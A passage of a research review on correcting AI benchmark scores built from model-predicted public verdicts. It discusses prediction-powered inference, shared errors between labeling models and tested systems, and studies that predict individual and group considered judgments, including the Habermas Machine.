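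Rankings can go wrong for the same reason. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when one model labels a test with two possible answers per item, and every system under test is right wherever the labeling model is right, the ranking is exactly reversed. The better systems answer more of the mislabeled items correctly, and each of those answers is marked wrong. A partial version of this happened on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Labels from Llama 3 70B, which were 79% accurate, badly scrambled the order of the ten best models.

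The errors of the labeling model and the tested system are likely to overlap heavily if both learned from the same text, or if one learned from the other's output. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research on the second case, called preference leakage, in which a model used as a judge favors systems related to it. Deliberated verdicts add another risk, because both models have read much ordinary opinion and probably few records of deliberation. On items where deliberation reverses the majority, both may therefore give the answer most people held beforehand. The benchmark would then reward systems for repeating first reactions on the items that made deliberation worth paying for.

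Teams already combine human and model labels in this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test of code quality with 54 cases. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39. The paper reports both this limited human scoring and its use of a single model family for all agents and judges as limitations. Because they share a model family, the results can't show how much of the agreement reflects shared errors.

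A team can correct a system's score with the same estimator. In the case of complete overlap, the system would match about 190 of the 200 model labels on the deliberated items but only about 160 of the panels' verdicts. The correction therefore lowers the score by 15 points, from 95% to 80%. The standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 2.7 points using the 200 deliberated items alone. Together, the 1,800 predicted labels add about as much precision as 45 more deliberations would.

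Each system needs its own correction. Suppose two systems are both right 80% of the time, but one system's errors overlap completely with those of the predicted labels and the other's are independent of them. They score 95% and 71% against those labels. Shifting both scores by the same amount would leave the 24-point gap, even though the systems are equally accurate. Mozer shows that, in general, the bias in a comparison between experimental groups equals the difference between their average prediction errors, and that collecting more labels does not reduce it. Comparisons between topics have the same problem if the model that predicts verdicts is more lenient about health care than about immigration. The published benchmark should therefore mark which items people deliberated on, so that users can compute their own corrections.

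### How much the predictions are worth

The value of the predictions depends on their correlation with the verdicts. According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), predictions reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a fraction equal to about the square of the correlation. The table applies this rule to a team that has deliberated on 200 items and gives the predictions their best weight.

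| Correlation between prediction and verdict | What 200 deliberated items are worth in a very large benchmark | What they are worth in a benchmark of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 items | 218 items |
| 0.5 | 267 items | 258 items |
| 0.7 | 392 items | 358 items |
| 0.9 | 1,053 items | 738 items |

Recent results mostly belong in the upper rows. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, predicted 83 opinion and health outcomes in two large US surveys from respondents' characteristics. Models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by about 7% to 12%, while language models increased it by less. A team that predicts panels' verdicts might do better or worse, but if its gain were similar, 200 deliberations would have an effective sample size of only 214 to 224.

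Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much predicted labels can help in scoring AI systems. If the labeling model is no more accurate than the system it scores, the squared correlation between the true and measured scores cannot exceed one half, so the predictions can at most double the effective number of human labels. In their experiments, the gain stayed below that limit except when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit would not apply if predicting a panel's verdict were considerably easier than the system's own task. On a benchmark of verdicts, though, the system's task is also to reach the panel's verdict, so labeling seems unlikely to be easier unless the labeling model has information the system lacks, such as the results of a quick survey on each item.

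The correction can also make the estimate worse when labels are scarce, because the team has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2) for the weighted version to beat a plain average of *n* human labels. With 200 deliberated items, the threshold is 0.07. But if the team wants separate figures for 20 topics with ten deliberated items each, the threshold is 0.35, and many models might not reach it on every topic.

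A team that uses predicted labels still needs the correction. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared machine translation systems using human ratings and automatic scores. Confidence intervals computed from a language model's scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of 95%. After correction with human ratings, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. But with few human ratings, the usual significance test could produce too many false positives, and Gao and colleagues found a permutation test more reliable.

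### Choosing which items to deliberate on

Everything so far assumes that the team chose the 200 items at random. The team may have good reason to favor contested items, because the model probably makes most of its mistakes on them and panels learn little by discussing questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Unequal selection is fine if the team knows each item's probability of being chosen and weights the errors accordingly.

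Suppose a quick survey shows that 500 of the 2,000 items are contested, and the team deliberates on 100 of those and 100 of the other 1,500. On the contested items the model makes 40 errors and overstates acceptability by a net 20 points. On the others it makes 6 errors and overstates it by a net 4 points. Contested items are a quarter of the benchmark, so the correction is 0.25 × (−20) + 0.75 × (−4) = −8 points, and the corrected share is 54%. The standard error falls from about 2.5 to 2.2 points, because more of the deliberations went to items on which the model was unreliable. A simple average over the 200 deliberated items would count contested items as half the benchmark, giving a correction of −12 points and a share of 50%.

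Every item must have some chance of being selected for deliberation. A team that deliberated only on the items with the least confident predictions would never discover the model's confident mistakes, and no weighting could make up for that. The same applies if the team excludes items that seem too technical or too offensive for a panel. It can still publish predictions for these items, but it can't correct those predictions and should leave them out of any claim about the benchmark as a whole.

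Using verdicts from existing deliberative polls is harder to justify. Organizers choose topics for reasons such as public importance and the availability of good briefing materials, so nobody knows how likely a given item was to be chosen. A team could try to estimate these chances from features of the items, such as their topic and how divided opinion is. This works if the features capture everything that affects both the choice of items and the verdicts. Song and colleagues warn that otherwise the results will be biased, and so will an average of the human labels alone.

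A team can also choose items in stages, using the first verdicts to decide where the model most needs checking. The simplest procedure gives each item its own probability of selection and draws each one independently, so the total varies. A team expecting 200 items could easily end up with 180 or 220, which is a problem if it has already booked rooms for 200. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) describes a sampling design that keeps these unequal probabilities but fixes the total. The team should also set that total in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, notes that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand. If the team kept adding deliberations until the interval looked narrow enough, the interval would be unreliable.

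### Uncertain predictions and abstention

A model can give the probability that a panel will accept an item instead of a label. Well-calibrated probabilities are more informative than labels, because panels will accept about 70% of the items assigned 0.7, while a label would call all of them acceptable. When Dorner and colleagues used a model's probabilities instead of its single best answer, the gain from correction rose in every comparison, but it stayed below a factor of two for the strongest system they tested.

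But calibration does not solve the problem of shared errors. Suppose the team gives a system 0.7 points whenever it answers "acceptable" on one of these items and 0.3 points whenever it answers "unacceptable". A system that correctly identified the 30% the panels would reject would average only 0.58 points on these items, while one that always answered "acceptable" would average 0.7. The scoring is fair only if the system's answers carry no information about the verdict beyond what the probability already provides.

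The team could also publish labels only where the model is confident. If it abstained on 540 of the 1,800 items and was right on 95% of the rest, the team would have 1,260 predicted labels with about 63 errors, far fewer than 270. *Bias-bounded* methods can guarantee a minimum rate of agreement with people, but the guarantee in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* applies only to the cases the model chooses to judge. The model will mostly abstain on close questions, and the AI systems being tested probably do worse on those too. A system that scored 90% on the published labels and 60% on the other items would score 81% on all 1,800.

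It is therefore better to use abstentions to direct deliberation than to discard the items. The team can deliberate on a random sample of the 540, weight the results, and report a score for the whole set. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proposes a similar idea. It notes that a model's accuracy is rarely uniform and that adding its weaker predictions can make an estimate worse, so it proposes using the predictions selectively.

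### Whether a predicted verdict has any authority

Even if the predictions were excellent, it would still be unclear whether a team could present them as the public's considered judgment. The case for doing so is that a deliberative poll is also an estimate, since it uses its participants' conclusions to infer what everyone else would conclude. Predicted verdicts extend this inference to questions the participants did not discuss, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* already uses the preferences of some participants to estimate those of a whole population. If a model matched new panels' verdicts as well as another panel would, it might seem arbitrary to accept the panel's estimate as the public's judgment but reject the model's.

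The two inferences are not equally well supported, though. Random selection lets the organizers of a poll calculate how far its result is likely to be from what the whole population would have concluded. A team can do the same for the corrected share of acceptable items, but not for the predicted verdict on a particular item, where it has only the model's record on other items. So even on this argument, the 54% has a stronger claim to the standing of a deliberative poll than any of the 1,800 labels does.

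Some critics reject the argument altogether. Small and colleagues (2023) studied the use of language models on Polis, an online platform where participants submit statements and vote on each other's. They warn that accurate vote prediction creates an incentive to replace participants with simulations. They think this would amplify existing biases and eliminate benefits of taking part, such as mutual understanding and a sense of civic power. It could also undermine people's trust in the process. They accept vote prediction only as a way to amplify what participants have contributed.

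This objection is weaker if a team can afford 200 deliberations and will hold all 200 whether or not it uses a model, because the model then takes no one's place in a deliberation. It is stronger for the next edition of the benchmark, when a sponsor may ask why the team needs 200 deliberations if 50 were enough to check the model. The figures above give part of the answer. The predictions add so little precision that holding fewer deliberations would usually widen the margin of error.

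Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedures used to represent it, so polls and AI summaries are both fallible representations. In their view, these representations can be reasonable if they respond to real changes in what people think, and they can help a public understand itself, but they should not settle binding decisions or justify decisions already made. By this standard, labels that the team never checks against new panels would be hard to defend, because they would stay the same however much people's views changed.

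How much of this matters depends on how people use the labels. A researcher comparing two chatbots with corrected scores needs the predictions to be informative, but doesn't need them to have authority. A company relies on a single label if it defends a chatbot's refusal to answer a question by saying that the public would support the refusal after deliberation. That label may be one of the 270 wrong ones, so the company should have people deliberate on the question before making the claim.

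## Experiments that predict one person's considered judgment

The first researchers to study how well a model can predict deliberated verdicts started with individuals. In 2018, Evans and colleagues tried to predict a person's *slow judgments*, made after several minutes of work, from *fast judgments*, which people make within seconds. Their definition of a slow judgment allows discussion, but everyone in their experiment worked alone. They therefore studied private reflection, whose outcome depends on the person, the question and whatever the person looks up. The outcome of a group deliberation also depends on who else takes part and what they say.

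### Quick answers as side information

A student's opinion of an online lecture after 30 seconds helps predict what the same student would think after checking the lecturer's sources, and it is much quicker to collect. Other students' opinions help too. A film service can similarly guess a viewer's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes, a technique called *collaborative filtering*. Evans and colleagues wanted to combine many fast judgments with a few slow ones to predict the slow ones they didn't have.

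The study used two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, participants judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other task, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and they could search the web. The statements and correct answers came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In both tasks, participants gave the probability that the statement was true and tried to get as close to the correct answer as possible.

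Each participant answered every question three times, with more time to revise after the first and second answers. Measured from the start, the deadlines were 15, 75 and 255 seconds for the Fermi questions and 30, 120 and 480 seconds for the political statements. People could finish early, and some "slow" answers took 30 seconds or less.

The Fermi data contain 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions. The PolitiFact data contain 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. Most participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities, and the median participant answered only five questions per task. Because a third of the judgments were slow, there were fewer than three slow judgments per Fermi question and about 1.5 per PolitiFact statement.

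To imitate a tight budget, Evans and colleagues hid many of the slow judgments from the models. The training data kept the slow judgment for 10% of person–question pairs in the "light" version and 3% in the "heavy" version. For each slow judgment in the test, they also removed the same person's medium judgment on the same question from the training data and, four times out of five, the fast one. The models therefore usually had to predict a person's slow judgment from other people's judgments on that question and the person's own judgments on other questions.

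Evans and colleagues tried five methods:

- **Nearest neighbors** predicts an answer from those of people who answered similarly elsewhere.
- **Singular value decomposition (SVD)** describes each person and each question by a few numbers learned from the answers, and combines them into a prediction.
- **Neural collaborative filtering** feeds similar numbers into a neural network that predicts all three answers in sequence.
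- **Linear neural collaborative filtering** does the same but forces the answers to change in a straight line over time.
- **Hierarchical Bayesian regression** pools everyone's answers to a question and models how they change over time, ignoring both the wording of the question and who answered.

For comparison, a "clairvoyant mean" model was given the correct answer to each question and predicted people's average response to questions with that answer. The table gives each method's mean squared error, with its skill score relative to always guessing 50% in parentheses.

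| Method | PolitiFact, no masking | PolitiFact, heavy masking | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 (0) | 0.137 (0) | 0.138 (0) | 0.138 (0) |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.127 (0.07) | 0.133 (0.03) | 0.115 (0.17) | 0.134 (0.03) |
| SVD | 0.124 (0.09) | 0.127 (0.07) | 0.102 (0.26) | 0.112 (0.19) |
| Neural | 0.130 (0.05) | 0.129 (0.06) | 0.136 (0.01) | 0.138 (0.00) |
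| Linear neural | 0.131 (0.04) | 0.135 (0.01) | 0.137 (0.01) | 0.141 (−0.02) |
| Bayesian regression | 0.123 (0.10) | 0.127 (0.07) | 0.098 (0.29) | 0.114 (0.17) |
| Clairvoyant mean | 0.112 (0.18) | 0.112 (0.18) | 0.111 (0.20) | 0.111 (0.20) |

Even the best of these results are modest. Taking square roots gives a typical error in percentage points, which the regression reduced from about 37 to 31 on the Fermi questions and from 37 to 35 on the political statements. The regression still beat the clairvoyant mean on the Fermi questions, probably because other people's answers also contain information about how hard a question is and which mistakes people tend to make on it. This is mildly encouraging for value questions, where a model has no correct answer to use.

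### What the 2018 test measured

Evans and colleagues withheld random person–question pairs, so the test questions could also appear in the training data. The results therefore don't show how well any of these methods would do on a question nobody has answered. The regression, which was the best method without masking, could not make an informed prediction for such a question because it doesn't use the question's text.

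Heavy masking is closer to a benchmark team's situation. At most about 190 slow judgments on Fermi questions remained in the training data, so more than nine in ten of the 2,379 questions had none. The models mainly used quick answers to predict slow ones, much as a team would if it surveyed people on all 2,000 items and deliberated on a few. The best skill scores with heavy masking were 0.19 for the Fermi questions and 0.07 for the political statements.

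But those scores are relative to guessing 50%. The study has no baseline that assumes judgments stay the same after deliberation, and copying the average fast judgment on each question might have done as well.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. One of their three reasons was that fast and slow judgments were too similar. People often started near 50% and became more confident with time, but their slow judgments were only a little more accurate on average. Another reason was that differences between participants were hard to distinguish from noise. When the researchers ranked people by their accuracy on half of the data and checked the ranking on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. Collaborative filtering therefore had few reliable differences between participants to use. This matters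 less to a team that wants group verdicts and doesn't need to tell participants apart.

The third reason, that the models could not use the questions themselves, matters most for labeling new items. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models the researchers tried were hard to train without overfitting. Evans and colleagues suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments, or choosing a task for which existing language models were already useful. They also recommended questions without an objective answer. They had tried one such task, asking researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but volunteers did not provide enough data.

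### A test against the quick answer

A small experiment compared forecasters' predictions of a researcher's conclusions with her own quick estimates. *Part 2: Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. She spent three minutes on each and estimated where her opinion would end up after much more research. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of work. She would research only eight of the ten claims, chosen at random, so the forecasters had to take every claim seriously.

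The experiment used a log score, which is closer to 0 the more probability a forecast gives to what happens. The combined forecast of a group recruited through forecasting and effective altruism networks predicted Van Nostrand's considered judgment far better than her own quick estimates did. The group scored about −0.5, roughly like giving 70% to an event that then occurs, while her estimates scored about −4, like giving it around 5%. A second group, recruited from an online platform for paid tasks, did not know whose judgment they were predicting and did about as badly as her quick estimates.

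Part of the gap may be due to Van Nostrand's overconfidence, since the organizers suggest that the forecasters helped mostly by being less certain than she had been. Before reaching her conclusions, she also read the sources the forecasters had found, though not their opinions, and this may have moved her toward their predictions. The organizers estimated that a prediction cost 20% more than having her research the claim. With one researcher and eight factual claims, the experiment shows only that such predictions are possible. But its design would suit a benchmark, because forecasters could predict 100 claims just as well when the researcher can check only ten.

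### What language models have changed

The third obstacle in the 2018 project is now much smaller. A current language model can read an item nobody has answered and make a reasonable guess without training on the dataset. It also knows enough to answer many of the Fermi questions and assess many of the political claims. The clairvoyant mean gives a rough idea of how much that knowledge helps. Its skill on the political statements was 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the best of the original models. Knowing the facts helps less on a question about refugees, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what to do.

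Repeating the experiment with a current model would take little effort. The web app for collecting judgments has closed, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, which ran the study with Oxford researchers. But the project's code repository still contains the questions and people's answers. Anyone could withhold whole questions and compare a language model's predictions with the average fast judgment. But the answers have been public for years, so some may be in the model's training data.

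Language models can also use descriptions of people. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review, mentions interview-based simulations of more than 1,000 real people that reached 85% fidelity on ordinary survey answers, rather than considered judgments. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from text those people had written. Many predictions stayed close to the average person's answers, which keeps the average error low but reveals little about any one person, so such simulations can look more personal than they are. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

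### Models that learn from a person's reflections

If people work out their preferences partly by thinking about them, a model might learn more from their thinking than from a list of their answers. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a chatbot on this idea in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched an animated character on a small farm and judged whether its behavior was respectful. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone, using scenarios adapted from the Moral Machine, an online experiment.

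The dialogue has two stages. In the first, the system groups the available scenarios by similarity and shows the participant a typical one from each group. The participant explains what is right or wrong with the behavior in each. A language model (GPT-3.5 in these studies) then guesses which features the participant is focusing on and suggests others to consider. The participant replies, and can revise the earlier feedback if these suggestions changed his or her mind. In the second stage, the system finds the scenario for which its prediction is least certain and asks the participant to judge and explain that one too.

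The system gives the language model the whole conversation and a new scenario, and asks which label this participant would choose. Blair and colleagues call this method, which does not train a model on the results, a *verbal reward model*. They compared it with a version that received a participant's examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on the participants' labels.

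| Method | Respectful behavior, 21 people | Moral Machine, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reward model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal reward model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column shows *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on the two labels so that a model gains nothing by always choosing the more common one.

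Dialogue helped in both studies, but the evidence from the Moral Machine study is weak. With 20 test scenarios for each of nine participants, the gain from 53% to 65% amounts to about 22 more correct predictions out of 180. The *p*-value was 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4 to 27 percentage points. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, which suggests that one or two participants gained much more than the rest. The participants were all aged 18 to 33 and at one university, so the result justifies trying the method on a larger sample but doesn't show how much it would help a typical citizen, or whether it would help at all on questions about immigration.

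In the Moral Machine study, labels alone did much better than the dialogue. Thirty labels gave 79% accuracy and took about seven minutes, estimated from the roughly 12 minutes participants spent labeling 50 scenarios. The dialogue gave 65% and took more than 18 minutes on average. The dialogue did better in the farm study, where participants disagreed more about what counts as respectful and a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. A newer language model might narrow the gap in the Moral Machine study, since GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper came out.

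It is also unclear how much the reflection contributed. The model that was given the dialogue had more text about each person, which could explain the improvement even if nobody's opinions had changed. Only seven of the 21 participants in the farm study went back to revise their feedback, and only one of the nine in the Moral Machine study did. The system may also have made people more predictable by suggesting what to look for. In interviews, some participants in the farm study said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Nobody labeled the scenarios before the dialogue, so the studies cannot measure whether opinions shifted.

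### Earlier judgments and stated reasons

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaJudge*, tested a similar approach with more data. They had 32 professional annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses and say which was more helpful or less harmful, or that they had no preference. For each criterion, 21 annotators judged 100 pairs each. The annotators then watched a replay of their mouse movements and clicks and explained their decisions aloud. Language models received up to eight of a person's judgments, with or without the reasons, and predicted that person's judgments on 60 other pairs. The 2018 study had no such test on new items.

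Without any examples, the models matched a given annotator 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. (Random guessing among three options would score 33%.) Examples from that annotator raised these figures to an average of 48% and 51% across all the versions that He and colleagues tried. The best version for both tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons, reached 58% and 56%. He and colleagues compared 64 versions on the same test items, though, so the best one's lead is partly luck.

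Adding reasons to the examples improved accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points. But a judgment took just under a minute and explaining it took about five, so a benchmark team could collect four or five more judgments in the time it takes to record one explanation. On the other hand, accuracy barely rose between four examples and eight, so a few well-explained cases may help more than a longer list.

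Ignoring the items and always predicting a person's most common answer would be right about 50% of the time on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness. The average version of PersonaJudge was not significantly better on either. One reason is that the models seldom predicted "no preference", which annotators chose for 44% of the harmlessness pairs and 31% of the helpfulness pairs. People who often had no preference, or often disagreed with the majority, were harder to predict.

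He and colleagues argue that the models did learn something about individual annotators. Their best evidence is that using examples from the right person rather than the wrong one improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points on harmlessness and 4 on helpfulness. They also note that when an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models still gave the annotator's answer 36% or 37% of the time, although copying the majority would never be right in those cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

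For a benchmark, other people's answers to the new item may be more useful than the same person's answers to old ones. He and colleagues' disagreement rates imply that one other annotator's answer would match the target annotator's about 60% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness. On the same items, PersonaJudge versions averaged 49% and 53%. The comparison somewhat favors the other annotator, because it leaves out items on which all three annotators gave different answers. Even so, one stranger's quick answer predicted the person's answer at least as well as a language model given a handful of that person's past judgments.

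None of these were deliberated verdicts. The annotators explained their choices only afterwards, and their explanations may partly be rationalizations. Judges' decisions are closer to deliberated verdicts, since judges study a case and give their reasons in writing. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) proposes predicting a judge's answer in a new case from a profile of that judge's earlier opinions. The model does not see the judge's name or whether the judge sided with the majority, so it cannot simply recall what a famous judge decided.

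### How consistent one person is

The maximum accuracy for predicting an individual's judgments depends on how often people contradict themselves. He and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so nobody knows whether 58% is far from that maximum. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people contradict themselves when choosing which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analyzed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session.

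On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Even a model that always predicted a person's usual answer would therefore be right only about 80% to 94% of the time. Participants were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other, and these difficult cases are the ones a team would most want people to deliberate on. Slower answers were also slightly less consistent, so taking longer doesn't guarantee a more stable view.

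Models predicted consistent people more accurately than inconsistent ones. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each participant's choices. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for the most stable group. Predictions for the unstable group also usually got worse as more time passed since training.

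Some participants came to rely more heavily on whichever factor mattered most to them, perhaps because they were working out what they really thought, or perhaps because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should learn from changes caused by reflection and ignore those caused by fatigue, but that choices alone don't reveal the cause. A benchmark team has the same problem if it asks people to reflect on their own and records only their final answers. Asking for reasons would help the team distinguish the two, even if it adds little to predictive accuracy.

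### When someone else supplies the argument

Group deliberation, unlike private reflection, exposes people to other people's arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) studied the simplest case, in which one person reads one argument. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. Chen and colleagues matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. They asked eight language models to play the author of the post and say whether each reply had changed their view.

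The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.5 did best. Accuracy did not clearly depend on whether the post was about facts, values or policy. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another much more than with the people, so a majority vote among them would probably not help much.

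These results do not show how predictable such changes of mind are. The models had only the authors' posts to go on and had no outcomes from other exchanges to learn from. Chen and colleagues did not test how well other people could do the same task, and perhaps nobody could do it well.

For most of these models, the errors would not even cancel out in a group average. Half of the replies had changed someone's mind, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers put the share at about 80% and GLM-4.7's at only about a third. In a simulated group, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would probably overestimate how far opinion moves and GLM-4.7 would underestimate it.

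## Language models trained on the records of deliberating groups

A model may predict changes of mind better after learning from thousands of real groups. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models on records of small groups in the UK that were looking for common ground on political questions. These models predict how much each member would agree with a statement written for the whole group. The researchers tested them on topics absent from the training data, as a benchmark team would need to do. But the models predict agreement with a statement rather than a verdict, and the participants never spoke to one another.

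### How the reward model works

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited groups of four or five people online and asked them questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion and was told not to look anything up. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then turned the group's opinions into several candidate consensus statements. Participants rated their agreement with each statement and its quality from 1 to 7. They rated everything twice, and the researchers discarded the ratings of about a third of participants as too inconsistent.

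The remaining ratings were used to train an *opinion-conditioned reward model*. The model takes a question, one person's written opinion on it and a candidate statement, and returns a score predicting how much that person would agree with the statement.

The training used pairs of statements. A participant who rated six statements supplied up to 15 pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs with ratings more than one point apart, because this worked better in practice. Two rounds of data collection produced 10,434 pairs. If the model gives statements A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the usual formula for the probability that the person prefers A is

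P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives 88%. Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probabilities to the preferences people expressed.

To choose a statement for the whole group, the system generates 16 candidates, scores each one for every member and combines the scores with a *social welfare function*:

W = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

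Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s score, and α determines how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. With α = 0, W is the average score. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group.

One group of four considered whether to ban smoking in the home. Its members gave agreement ratings of 5, 7, 3 and 7 to a statement supporting a ban in public places but not in homes, and 4, 6, 2 and 4 to one supporting a ban in homes with children. The first statement has both the higher average (5.5 against 4) and the higher minimum (3 against 2), so a model that predicted these ratings correctly would choose it under either rule.

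Bakker and colleagues compared three such rules in an experiment and found no reliable difference in how people rated the chosen statements. They suggest that this is because statements with high average agreement already tend to satisfy dissenters. Another reason may be that the pairwise training compares only statements rated by the same person, so adding 5 to all of one person's predicted scores would fit the training data equally well. This would not change which statement has the highest average, but the person might then never have the lowest score and so have no influence under the minimum rule.

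### Topics missing from the training data

Bakker and colleagues used a language model to write their questions, removed unsuitable ones by hand and sorted the remaining 2,922 into more than 100 topics. They set aside 14 whole topics, containing 302 questions, to test the trained model on new topics. They withheld another 300 questions from the other topics to test it on new items about familiar topics, and used the remaining 2,320 for training.

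The paper gives the reward model's accuracy on withheld questions only in a chart, without exact figures. The model picked the preferred statement more often than six simple rules did. Five of these rules choose the statement that shares more wording with the person's opinion, and the other chooses the longer statement. The second round of training data raised the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. A harder baseline, picking the statement that other people liked better, would show how much the person's opinion improves the model's predictions.

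The ratings of the final statements provide better evidence. New participants rated statements that the reward model had chosen from 16 candidates, along with single statements from the same generator. Using the reward model to choose raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 13% on familiar topics and about 30% on new ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The groups that discussed new topics were also smaller and disagreed on fewer questions (37% against 51%), which may have made them more likely to agree with a statement. Participants preferred the best AI statement to the best opinion written by another group member 65% of the time on familiar topics and 59.5% of the time on new ones.

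Overall, the reward model seems to have performed nearly as well on new topics, but these may have been less new than they sound. The questions all concern issues in UK politics, and nearly all ask what "we" or the government should do, so a model that has learned how people react to many bans and taxes has some basis for predicting how they will react to another.

The judge model in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also takes a question, one person's opinion and a text about the group's views as input. But its 3,600 training examples cover only ten questions, and it did much worse on two new ones. The correlation between its predictions and people's ratings of how well a summary represented them fell from 0.47 on the ten questions to 0.20 on the new ones. For ratings of whether policymakers should use the summary, which are closer to a verdict, it fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

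Part of this drop may have occurred because the test on the original questions was easy. Six people rated each summary, and the researchers split the ratings at random, so nearly every summary in the test had also appeared in the training data with someone else's ratings. The drop is probably due mainly to the small number of questions, though the two studies measured success differently. A team with 200 deliberated items falls between ten questions and 2,320, and it would have to test its model on topics left out of training to find out how well it transfers.

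### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed the method into the *Habermas Machine*, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, groups of about five wrote opinions, ranked the machine's statements, wrote criticisms of the winning statement and ranked revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes. At the start and end of a session, participants also rated their agreement with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high."

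The machine converts the reward model's scores into a predicted ranking of the candidate statements for each member, which avoids comparing one person's scores with another's. It then combines the rankings using a voting rule that prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes this as a simulated election, with perhaps 32 candidates. Members themselves rank only the four statements that do best. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences about the rest instead of asking for them.

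Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so this result provides little evidence about how the machine compares with professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the initial ones about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that their critiques contained information missing from their first opinions.

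The ratings before and after each session are more useful for predicting verdicts because they record opinion shifts. In the main experiments, the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue widened by about eight percentage points. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Participants reported that their view had not changed in 60% of cases and had moved closer to the group's in 30%.

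Tessler and colleagues replicated these results with 200 people selected to match the UK population. All the groups considered the same nine questions over three weekly sessions, so this replication comes closest, of all the DeepMind data, to a set of deliberated verdicts. Support rose from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK, from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride, and from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population. It rose less for a higher minimum wage (77% to 85%) and for reaching net zero emissions (75% to 80%), and views on Brexit did not change. The no-change baseline would have predicted the wrong majority on at least two of the nine questions.

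The reward model's task was to predict preferences between statements, not these shifts. Tessler and colleagues checked whether biased statements had caused the shifts by testing whether groups moved toward the side that the machine's statements favored, and found no significant relationship. This makes it less likely that bias caused the shifts, but it also suggests that the slant of the machine's statements would be a poor predictor of which way opinion will move.

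### Why agreement with a statement is not a verdict

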